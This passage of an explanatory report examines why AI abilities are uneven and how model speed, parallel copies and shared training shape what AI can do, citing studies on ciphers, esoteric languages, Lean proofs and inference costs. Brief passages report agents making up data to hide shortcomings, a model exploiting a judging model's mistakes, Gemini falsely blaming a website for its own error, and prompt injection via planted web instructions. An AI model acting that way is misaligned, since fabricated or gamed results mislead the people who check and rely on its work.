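Some skills also depend on other skills. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of nine models. The models learned copying first, simple string operations and fact extraction soon after, and multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar even across models with different training data (the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order). A model could usually turn "run" into "running", and write a word in capitals, before it could combine them to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

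This suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation, but combined tasks are also rarer than their parts, so the two causes are hard to separate. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites other accounts, in which skills are learned one after another like falling dominoes, or in which broad training prepares the model for a narrow skill. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer who wants one particular rare skill may find it more efficient to add examples of that task than to train a much larger model.

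### Ciphers and rare programming languages

Frequency also affects how reliably a model uses a skill it has partly learned. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks in which frequency should make no difference. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but with a shift of 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

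GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it gave the wrong answer when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31.

Reasoning models reduced the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. On the original tests, o1 handled rare versions of a task about as well as common ones. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged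 from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, though it got almost all of both right.

By 2026, researchers needed much harder tests to study the same question. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked models to solve them in Python and five obscure languages. GitHub, a code-sharing site, listed 684,596 projects under Python, and 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, two of the obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but their best score in any obscure language was about 11%.

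The designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so that result is weaker evidence for frequency than it seems. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a human expert in Python would struggle with it too. Much of the failure also depended on the working conditions. In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models run their programs as often as they liked and revise them before submitting. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems under these conditions, compared with at most 6% in the earlier study, even with a few rounds of feedback.

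The strongest agents succeeded largely by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which turned an unfamiliar task into a very familiar one. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. A written description of the method did not help the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stayed at 12, but a library of working Python helpers raised its score to 64.

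Rarity also poorly predicted which language would be hardest for an agent with these tools. Opus solved 87.5% of the problems in Shakespeare and 80% in Brainfuck, though Brainfuck had almost 200 times as many projects on GitHub. Rarity therefore predicts weakness best when a model has to answer without trying anything out.

### Practice with automatic checking

A model can also learn from its own attempts, if there is a way to check which ones worked. One round of reinforcement learning on a programming task might go as follows.

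1. Software asks the model for a function that finds the median, the middle value, of a list of numbers.
2. The model writes eight versions. They differ because it chooses tokens partly at random.
3. The software runs each version on lists whose medians it already knows. Two versions pass every test and score 1. The other six score 0.
4. The average score is 0.25, so the successful versions are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below.
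5. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices it made in the successful versions become more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences.

The process repeats over a great many tasks. Nobody has to show the model a good solution, so it can find methods that were never in its training data. But if all eight versions fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that round. The tests also have to catch faulty programs. If every test list has an odd number of entries, a program that fails on lists with an even number still passes every test.

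In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described this kind of training as the major new stage in building language models. He noted that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations. In a November 2025 post, also quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic score. In the copy of his argument on MarketNews, Karpathy says progress is jagged because tasks that fail these conditions have to improve through imitation or lucky generalisation.

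The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a bolder claim, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. Toner's example of planning a child's summer lacks most of them:

| Wei's property | Code with unit tests | A child's summer camps |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes, if the tests are right | Parents and children differ |
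| Checking takes seconds | Yes | The result is known in September |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Thousands | One summer per child per year |
| The score tracks quality closely | Usually | Weather and friendships interfere |
| Answers can be ranked | By tests passed or speed | Only roughly |

How hard a task is for a person has little to do with how early AI learns it. Wei points out that checking all the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. A sudoku, by contrast, is slow to solve but very easy to check.

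Some tasks are easy to check only after someone has done work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a competition or a good set of tests for a program. Developers can extend this approach to harder tasks by writing marking criteria and having a second model apply them. For the summer plan, the criteria could require that every week is covered, that the total stays within budget, and that each camp accepts children of that age. A model could practise meeting these criteria, but they would not cover whether the child will be miserable at sailing camp. A model trained to score well may also learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes.

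Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and nearly all benchmarks are easy to check. But as he says, a hard-to-check benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. Benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't tell from them how much worse AI does on such tasks. Easy checking is also not enough for AI to succeed. Proofs in Lean are easy to check, but even the best model in Adamczewski and Bloom's test failed on nearly all the Erdős problems, and a model that almost never finds a proof has very few successes to learn from.

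For a single valuable problem, developers can sometimes get round this with a very large search. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, measures them and builds on the best. It can look for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1, where any improvement is easy to measure. The method doesn't have to work on other problems, because people only want the answer to this one.

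What developers choose to train also matters. According to MarketNews's summary of a 2026 interview, Karpathy named training attention as a second cause of jaggedness, alongside how easily results can be checked. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026), a mainly theoretical paper, treats training as a fixed budget, so effort spent on one ability leaves less for others unless they share underlying skills. This would help explain why GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. Both subjects are easy to check, so the companies may have just divided their effort differently.

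### What the model can't see or try

Software splits text into tokens and gives a language model a number for each token instead of the letters. The word "strawberry" may become two or three tokens, and the model has to have learned their spelling separately. This is why counting the letters in a word has been harder for language models than summarising a page.

Pictures go through an image encoder, which typically divides them into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. This can lose fine detail, such as the exact point where two thin lines meet. Toner notes that models from late 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but struggled to say whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice.

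But lost detail can't fully explain poor eyesight. Grok read the eye charts far more accurately in its slower thinking mode than in its fast one. Unless the slower mode could enlarge the picture, the detail must have reached the fast mode too, which failed to use it.

Other information never reaches the encoder. A programmer can paste much of a project into a model's context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Toner contrasts this with a colleague's job managing research money at Georgetown University. The colleague works with several clumsy websites and partly outdated guidance documents, and has to know whom to call for an exception and stay on good terms with those people. A larger context window would not help much, because much of this has never been written down. Toner also expects that a system built to do the job at Georgetown would need rebuilding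 for the next university.

Some tasks are also difficult because people try to make the model fail. This isn't a problem for a scientist who uses a model for research and wants it to succeed, but a shop assistant on a public website will meet customers who try to trick it, and an agent that reads web pages may find instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Models have become harder to fool, but an average score is a poor measure of this kind of safety because attackers look for the one input that works, which may be one that no tester thought of. Toner expects military uses to suffer most, since the opponent has a strong incentive to keep looking for such inputs.

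Physical work limits both what a model can perceive and how fast it can practise. Toner, whose husband is a chemist, notes that these limits vary a lot between laboratories. In some materials research, a robot can mix powders or liquids and measure the result automatically. In her husband's laboratory, where she once saw a takeaway container taped to the equipment, researchers build a part, find that it doesn't quite fit, and build another. An experienced colleague could advise them over a video call, which makes the advice a purely mental task by some definitions, but it draws on decades of handling apparatus.

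Even office tasks can be slow to practise if mistakes cost money. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an agent that books travel. It has to learn from real failures, but few customers want it to get their flights wrong. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph in a research report, whereas a wrong purchase has to be returned. Narayanan thinks the consequences of errors explain why AI tools that write research reports became useful before agents that shop.

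Narayanan also says he would change his mind if training on games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations, because real-world practice would then be much less of a limit. Cotra considers this kind of carry-over a serious possibility.

### Evolution

On Moravec's account, people find seeing and moving easy because evolution equipped them for it, while engineers have to supply the same abilities through programming, data or computing power. This explains well why people misjudge difficulty, but it is less good at explaining the order in which machines have learned things. Long multiplication and research mathematics are both too recent for evolution to have shaped people for them. Machines could do the first in the 1950s but reached the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and the theory does not explain that gap of about seventy years.

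Machines became good at recognising objects, an ancient skill, once they had large collections of labelled photographs and enough computing power. Models are still worse than people at reading a clock face, which is a recent skill. Both cases are the opposite of what we would expect if older skills were harder to automate, as Moravec argued, though a defender of Moravec could reply that reading a clock depends on ancient eyesight.

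People seldom describe the skills with the longest evolutionary history, such as how hard to grip an egg. A robot practising with real eggs can make only one attempt at a time, and a person has to clean up afterwards. The frequency and checkability explanations therefore also predict that household robots will perform poorly, so their poor performance can't show which explanation is right.

McCoy and colleagues apply evolutionary reasoning to the model itself. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year, has a better memory for places than its relative the scrub jay, which depends less on hidden food. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, so people get backache from walking on two. In the same way, pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, and the model still tends to produce likely text when it is decoding a cipher. This version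 makes more specific predictions than Moravec's because researchers can measure how common a phrase is, and the cipher experiments supported it.

### Comparing the explanations

The explanations differ most in what they say would remove a weakness.

| Cause | Where it predicts weakness | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity in the training data | Unusual subjects, formats and answers | More examples, larger models, tools |
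| Results that are hard to check | Long-term plans, matters of taste | Better scoring rules |
| Missing input or costly practice | Fine visual detail, unwritten knowledge, physical work | Better encoders, access and simulations |
| A long evolutionary history in people | Seeing and moving | More computing power |

Image generators draw every clock at ten past ten, as watch advertisements do, clearly because that time is so frequent in their training pictures. More varied pictures should largely fix this. The summer plan is hard to learn because it is hard to check, so more training of the current kind would help only with the parts that a scoring rule covers. The Georgetown finance job would remain hard even for a model that had mastered every published document, unless it had access to the people and systems involved.

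Failures on eye charts are harder to explain. A program can generate millions of charts with known answers, so reading them has all the properties on Wei's list. Yet the Claude and Gemini models tested in July 2026 misread many of the symbols. Perhaps the companies had not trained their models to read eye charts, but the same explanation could be given for any failure on a checkable task.

This explanation does make one testable prediction, which is that developers should be able to remove a checkable weakness quickly once it becomes well known. Clock reading is a fair test because ClockBench made the problem well known and a computer can draw as many labelled clocks as needed. Models closed about two-thirds of the gap with people in a year, which fits the prediction. They still trailed people, so either developers had not made clocks a priority or something else, perhaps the encoders, was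 slowing progress.

Sensitivity to wording fits none of the explanations well. Shorter instructions halved Claude's accuracy on the eye charts, although the pictures were the same and short requests are common. The shop agent's failure to make a very profitable sale of drinks is just as hard to explain, because it had both prices and subtraction is among the most common and most easily checked skills.

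Toner describes another failure of this kind, from a 2025 experiment in which several AI agents competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini wrote a blog post saying that bugs had made the web store's publish button unresponsive, but it had been clicking in the wrong place. Poor vision could explain why Gemini missed the button, but not why it concluded that the website was broken.

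## How machine speed matters

A model's training determines which tasks it can do. How quickly the tasks get done depends on how fast one copy of the model works, how many copies work at once, and how many hours they run. These three factors, which people often lump together as "speed", multiply. A copy that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a person's 40. If it also works five times as fast as the person, and ten copies share the job, they do 4.2 × 5 × 10 = 210 weeks of human work in a week. This assumes that the copies can do the job and that it divides neatly into ten parts.

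### How fast one copy writes

The speed of one copy of a model is usually measured in tokens per second. A few years ago a model was fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, which Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* puts at 10 tokens per second. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, writes 52.8 tokens per second and has a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times as fast, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. *The Economics of LLM Inference*, by the blogger mlechner, reports that OpenAI has offered a coding model, GPT-Codex-5.3, at 1,000 tokens per second on special chips made by Cerebras.

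A 100-page document of 50,000 words is about 67,000 tokens. An adult reads ordinary prose at about 240 words a minute and types at perhaps 40.

| | Rate | Time for 100 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 words a minute | 20 hours 50 minutes |
| Person reading | 240 words a minute | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Old yardstick for models | 10 tokens a second | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 tokens a second | 21 minutes |
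| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 tokens a second | 8 minutes |
| GPT-Codex-5.3 on Cerebras chips | 1,000 tokens a second | 67 seconds |

The ordinary version of Opus 5 is about 60 times as fast as the typist, who is only copying. Someone who also had to work out what to write would take far longer than 21 hours.

Models read text much faster than they write it, because they can process all the input tokens in parallel but have to produce output tokens one at a time. In an idealised calculation for a single user, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives about a millisecond for reading 8,000 tokens and almost 900 milliseconds for writing 1,000.

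### Why token rate is not thinking speed

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate work before it answers. A model that writes 50 tokens per second and needs 3,000 tokens for a problem finishes in one minute. A model that writes 150 tokens per second but needs 30,000 tokens takes more than three minutes, although its token rate is three times as high.

For this reason the testing company Artificial Analysis also publishes the time each model takes per task, which is the number of tokens it writes divided by its speed. In mid-November 2026 the shortest times in its *Comparison of Models* were 0.6 minutes for GPT-6 Luna and 1.2 minutes for GPT-6.1 Terra, both set to reason as little as possible. Claude Fable 5.2, on its two most thorough settings, had the highest scores for intelligence.

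*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a rough rule that a model's writing speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. A high token rate may therefore just mean that the model is small. An agent also writes nothing while it waits for a program to run or a web page to load.

### The price of a fast answer

The chips that run a model have to read its parameters from memory to write each token. Reading them takes about as long for a hundred users as for one, so companies handle many users' requests in a batch. The chip designer Reiner Pope told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that serving users one at a time can make the economics a thousand times worse.

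Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000 back. With B users at once, the time to finish the whole batch is about

869 + 0.5B milliseconds, for up to about 869 users

1.5B milliseconds, for more than that

In the first formula, the 869 milliseconds are for reading the parameters, a cost that all the users share. In the second, the chips are already doing arithmetic as fast as they can, so extra users only lengthen the queue. The formulas give these results:

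| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per token (cheapest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 580 |
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 | 6.1 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 333 | 667,000 | 1 |

Real systems are slower than Epoch AI's calculation predicts. When Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 measured runs of a closely related model, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which alone would limit each user to 200 tokens per second. Long inputs also reduce the savings from large batches. With 25,000 input tokens instead of 8,000, adding users stops lowering the cost at 130 users rather than 869. This is partly why agents are expensive to run, as their inputs include a long record of what they have already done.

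Companies can charge for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists output from Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens, or $80 in a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. At those prices the 100-page document would cost $2.67 to write, or $5.33 in fast mode, plus the cost of any reasoning.

Spreading a model over more chips also makes it faster, but only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the network. In a simple version of Erdil's calculation, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers takes this long to write a token on N chips:

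0.64 × (√N − 1) + 42.4 / N milliseconds

The first term is the time the chips spend communicating, which grows as chips are added. The second is the time for reading the parameters, which the chips divide among themselves. One chip gives 24 tokens per second and 26 chips give about 235. A hundred chips give only about 162, at nearly four times the hardware cost of 26.

The number of copies is also limited. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running a model like Kimi K2.6. At 50 tokens per second each, that would be 10 million to 400 million copies working at once. The low figure is for inputs of 128,000 tokens, so it better fits agents on long jobs. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, which suggests that a company wanting a million agents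 would have to outbid other customers.

### Timing agents and people on the same work

Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, based the tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark on their own work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their work. It also examined whether a model overseen by a human could be cheaper and faster than an expert working alone. This comparison is more useful to an employer, because somebody has to read the model's work before it goes to a client.

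Checking and redoing a model's work can use up most of the time it saves. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours and a model a few minutes. The expert spends an hour checking the model's result and, half the time, has to do the whole task by hand. The average is then 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, about 1.6 times faster than the expert alone. A model that finished instantly would save only a few more minutes. A model that was right 90% of the time would cut the average to 1.7 hours, about four times faster than the expert alone. If checking took three hours instead of one, the original model would save only about half an hour.

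The time it takes to check a model's work depends on how the model fails. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents wrote programs to solve nearly everything, even design tasks, which people mostly do by eye with menus and a mouse. The agents' work was worse than the humans', and they often hid the shortcomings by making up data. A reviewer who suspects invented figures has to trace each one to its source, which can take longer than judging a clumsy draft with real data.

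Both studies date from October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Better agents reduce the hours people spend redoing bad work, but the hours spent checking fall only when people trust the agents enough to check less.

### Mathematics at machine speed

The largest time savings of 2026 came in work that a computer can check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in Lean with every step spelled out, so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. In August 2026 Anthropic did it in 11 days, using dozens of agents that wrote 13 million lines of Lean. One researcher occasionally gave the agents instructions, such as to finish a particular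 theorem soon.

Speed alone was not enough, because in the first attempts the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of the statements still to prove and how they depend on each other.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November a team of 1,000 agents repeated the job in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than before, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The agents wrote about 2 billion tokens instead of 6 billion, and their combined rate rose from about 6,300 tokens per second to about 19,400. Each change made the job roughly three times faster.

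That is only 19 tokens per second for each of the 1,000 agents, well below the speed of one ordinary copy of Opus 5. The agents presumably spent much of the run waiting for Lean to check their work, or for each other. The comparison is imperfect because the second team used a newer model and started with a list of milestones and 47 proved intermediate results from the first run.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Reading those pages would take about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, even at the pace of ordinary prose, which nobody could keep up. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalised the whole proof in 24 days. *The Classification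 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors, so the project also took a sizeable human effort.

As a rough human comparison for part of this work, 15 people took six years to formalise the odd-order theorem, one piece of the classification. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing used AI to formalise that theorem and three that build on it in about seven months. Their system ran 4.2 times faster when it handled independent tasks in parallel rather than in sequence.

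The structure of the proof helps explain why adding more copies speeds up the work only to a point. The Tsinghua group's network has 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependence is 458 steps. If every statement took equally long to prove, and none could be started until the ones it depends on were finished, even unlimited agents could work at most 30,298 / 458 ≈ 66 times as fast as one. Lean relaxes this limit, because an agent can use a statement that nobody has proved yet once its wording is settled. But if the wording turns out to be wrong, everything built on it may need to change.

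### The elliptic-curve seeds

Speed helped in a different way with a puzzle from cryptography. ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, relies on curves that the US National Security Agency generated from "seed" numbers in the 1990s. The agency never explained where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. The best explanation anyone had was that an employee had made them by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried to find the sentence, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for it.

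In October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that an internal Claude model had worked out the curves' origins in under half an hour. The agency had used an ordinary random number generator, not a sentence, and had started it from the time on the computer's clock. For the P-256 curve, that time was 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes rewriting the procedure and reproducing the seeds. He notes that ordinary software can now do the calculations in minutes, so the searchers had lacked the right guess rather than computing power. The story about the sentence had sent them in the wrong direction. A fast model can try many guesses in half an hour, and here each guess can be checked immediately because only a right one matches the published numbers exactly. Neither Valsorda nor the team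 at Anthropic found a convincing reason why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published.

### Amdahl's law

Most projects mix work that a model can speed up with work that it can't. Computer designers have a formula for this, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of a project's time goes to work that becomes s times faster, and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

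S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a model makes 60% of a project run 50 times faster. The whole project then runs 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 50), or about 2.4, times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes about 41, and 40 of those are spent on work that the model didn't speed up. Doubling the model's speed would save about 14 more hours.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project, at 50 times faster | Whole project, if that share took no time |
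|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times faster | 1.25 times faster |
| 60% | 2.4 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 90% | 8.5 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 34 times faster | 100 times faster |

Laboratory work is often near the top of the table. If a biologist spends one day planning an experiment and four days waiting for cells to grow, a model that plans 50 times faster shortens the cycle from five days to just over four. The laboratory gains more if the model plans several experiments that can run at the same time, but then it needs more incubators and people to look after them.

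Clinical trials are slower still. If a trial has to follow patients for a year, running more copies of a model can't shorten that year. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and test in the laboratory and six years to test in people. If the first four years of work went 50 times faster, the whole process would still take just over six years.

An optimist would object to the formula's assumption that the slow part stays the same. If nine out of ten drug candidates fail in trials, and a model chose candidates well enough that only eight failed, each successful drug would need half as many trials, though each trial would take just as long. But a model that chose candidates faster and no better would not produce this gain.

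Developers can also move work from the slow part to the fast part. In the 60% example, suppose the other 40% is human checking and developers automate half of it. The fast share rises to 80%, and the project becomes 4.6 times faster instead of 2.4. Speeding up the model without changing the checking could never make the project more than 2.5 times faster.

When Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. If a proof is written formally in Lean, the software checks each step automatically. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but that is a much smaller job. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to compare the statement with the one already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean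 proofs.

Few other fields have anything like Lean. A lawyer can't run a program that certifies a contract, and an engineer has to build a bridge, or at least simulate it, to test the design. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, so finishing a job of several years in 11 days is a poor guide to how much time AI will save elsewhere.

### Many attempts

Where checking is cheap, speed can turn a rare success into a reliable one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

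1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A person making one attempt per working day would need more than a year. A team of agents might make them all overnight, and a user who saw only the final answer could easily think the model was good at the task.

But the checker has to be very accurate. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 are right, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. About 110 answers pass, and about 100 of those are wrong. Mathematicians faced this problem long before computers. A prize of 100,000 gold marks, offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, brought in 621 incorrect attempts in its first year.

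Repeated attempts also help less when they fail for the same reason. A model that misreads a clock's hour hand tends to choose the same wrong numeral each time, and a vote among 300 readings would then produce that numeral too. If q is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open Erdős problems. These problems are a good test of how far speed can go, because Lean can check any proof. With a larger budget, the model would probably have solved more, but nobody knows how many of the other 66 needed an idea that it would not have produced in a million attempts.

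## What machines gain from data and copying

What a model can produce depends on its training, however many attempts it gets. During training, it processes more text than anyone could read. A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion English words. A person reading day and night at 240 words a minute would need about 214,000 years to read that much.

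This is why one model can answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, estimates that large chatbots hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said a model has to fit this knowledge into about a trillion connections, while a brain has 100 trillion. He thinks the lack of room forces a model to find what different subjects have in common. When he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, it answered that both are chain reactions. A hotter heap produces heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. The comparison may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the anecdote is weak evidence for his explanation.

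The same figures show that models learn inefficiently. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. Qwen3's training text was about 270,000 times as long as a child's 100 million words.

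That ratio exaggerates the inefficiency. No child learns organic chemistry and a hundred languages from 100 million words, so part of the extra text provides extra knowledge. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they can ask questions.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tries to separate the effect of training method from that of data quantity. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track, and compete mainly on tests of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winners, which used a network design called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a better-designed model can learn much of a language's grammar from a childhood's worth of text, but it can't learn tax law from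 text that never mentions tax. Inefficient learning does little harm where examples are plentiful, but it is a serious handicap where they are scarce, as with a new regulation, a rare disease or the habits of a single company.

### One training run, many copies

A developer pays for a training run once and can then load the same parameters onto any number of chips, whereas a medical school has to teach every class of students from the beginning. If a run cost $1 billion, training would cost $1,000 per copy with a million copies and $100 with ten million. Each copy still needs its own share of chips and electricity.

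Copying also changes which skills are worth teaching. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a model in the customs rules of a small country. No trading firm would spend that on training one employee, but a developer would recover it from 100,000 users who each paid $10 for the skill. This supports the argument that developers will work on models' weak areas, but only where enough customers want the same skill.

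Brains can't copy what they know in this way. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes a trade-off between copying and energy. Digital chips need a lot of power and precise manufacturing, which lets different machines run exactly the same model. A brain uses far less power because it exploits the quirks of its own cells, but this means its connection strengths would be useless in another brain, and a person's knowledge dies with them. A developer who has stored a model's parameters can rebuild it on new hardware.

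### Pooling what the copies learn

Identical networks can also share what they learn. Hinton argues that each copy can study different data, work out how its connections should change, and share those changes so that every copy benefits from all the data. People have to put what they have learned into sentences. Hinton estimates that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that people exchange about 10 bits a second. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. At the human rate, conveying that much would take about 3,200 years and ten billion sentences.

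Hinton has given different estimates of how much more efficiently machines share information than people do. His estimate is millions of times in the Bristol abstract and billions in the interview. His figure of trillions of bits a second would make it at least 100 billion.

The two figures also measure different things. A hundred bits is an estimate of what a sentence tells the listener, while a trillion bits is the raw size of the exchange, much of which may be redundant. Even if 99.9% of it were redundant, a person would need three years to say the remaining billion bits. But a few bits can help a listener a lot if they already know the subject. For example, "The seeds came from the computer's clock" would have immediately ended the search for the elliptic-curve joke sentence.

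Developers use this kind of sharing in nearly every large training run:

1. They load identical parameters onto many groups of chips.
2. Each group processes a different part of the next batch of text.
3. Each group calculates how much to raise or lower every parameter to predict its own part better.
4. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every group applies the same average, so all of them hold identical parameters again when the next batch begins.

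Suppose one parameter is 2.40 and four groups compute changes of +0.10, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.08. The average is +0.04, so the parameter becomes 2.44 everywhere, including in the third group, whose text alone would have lowered it.

If the parts are equal in size, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. Parallel training therefore takes less time but needs just as many examples. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill and only 200 exist, a thousand copies training at once still have only those 200 to learn from.

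The time saving matters more as runs get longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and that longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, and on current trends developers would reach that limit around 2027. After that, growth in scale would have to slow or come from using more chips in parallel, perhaps in several data centres.

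This pooling normally stops when training does. Released copies have fixed parameters, so a copy that works out how one firm files its invoices doesn't pass that knowledge on to copies working for other firms. To share it, the developer has to collect records of use and train on them.

### Learning from users

The company behind the coding tool Cursor has described in detail how it does this. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. These requests produce a record of which suggestions programmers accepted.

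In a simplified version of the scoring rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its average score is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15, so training pushes the model to make the first and hold back the second. Each adjustment requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version, collected reactions to it, and was ready for the next adjustment within one and a half to two hours.

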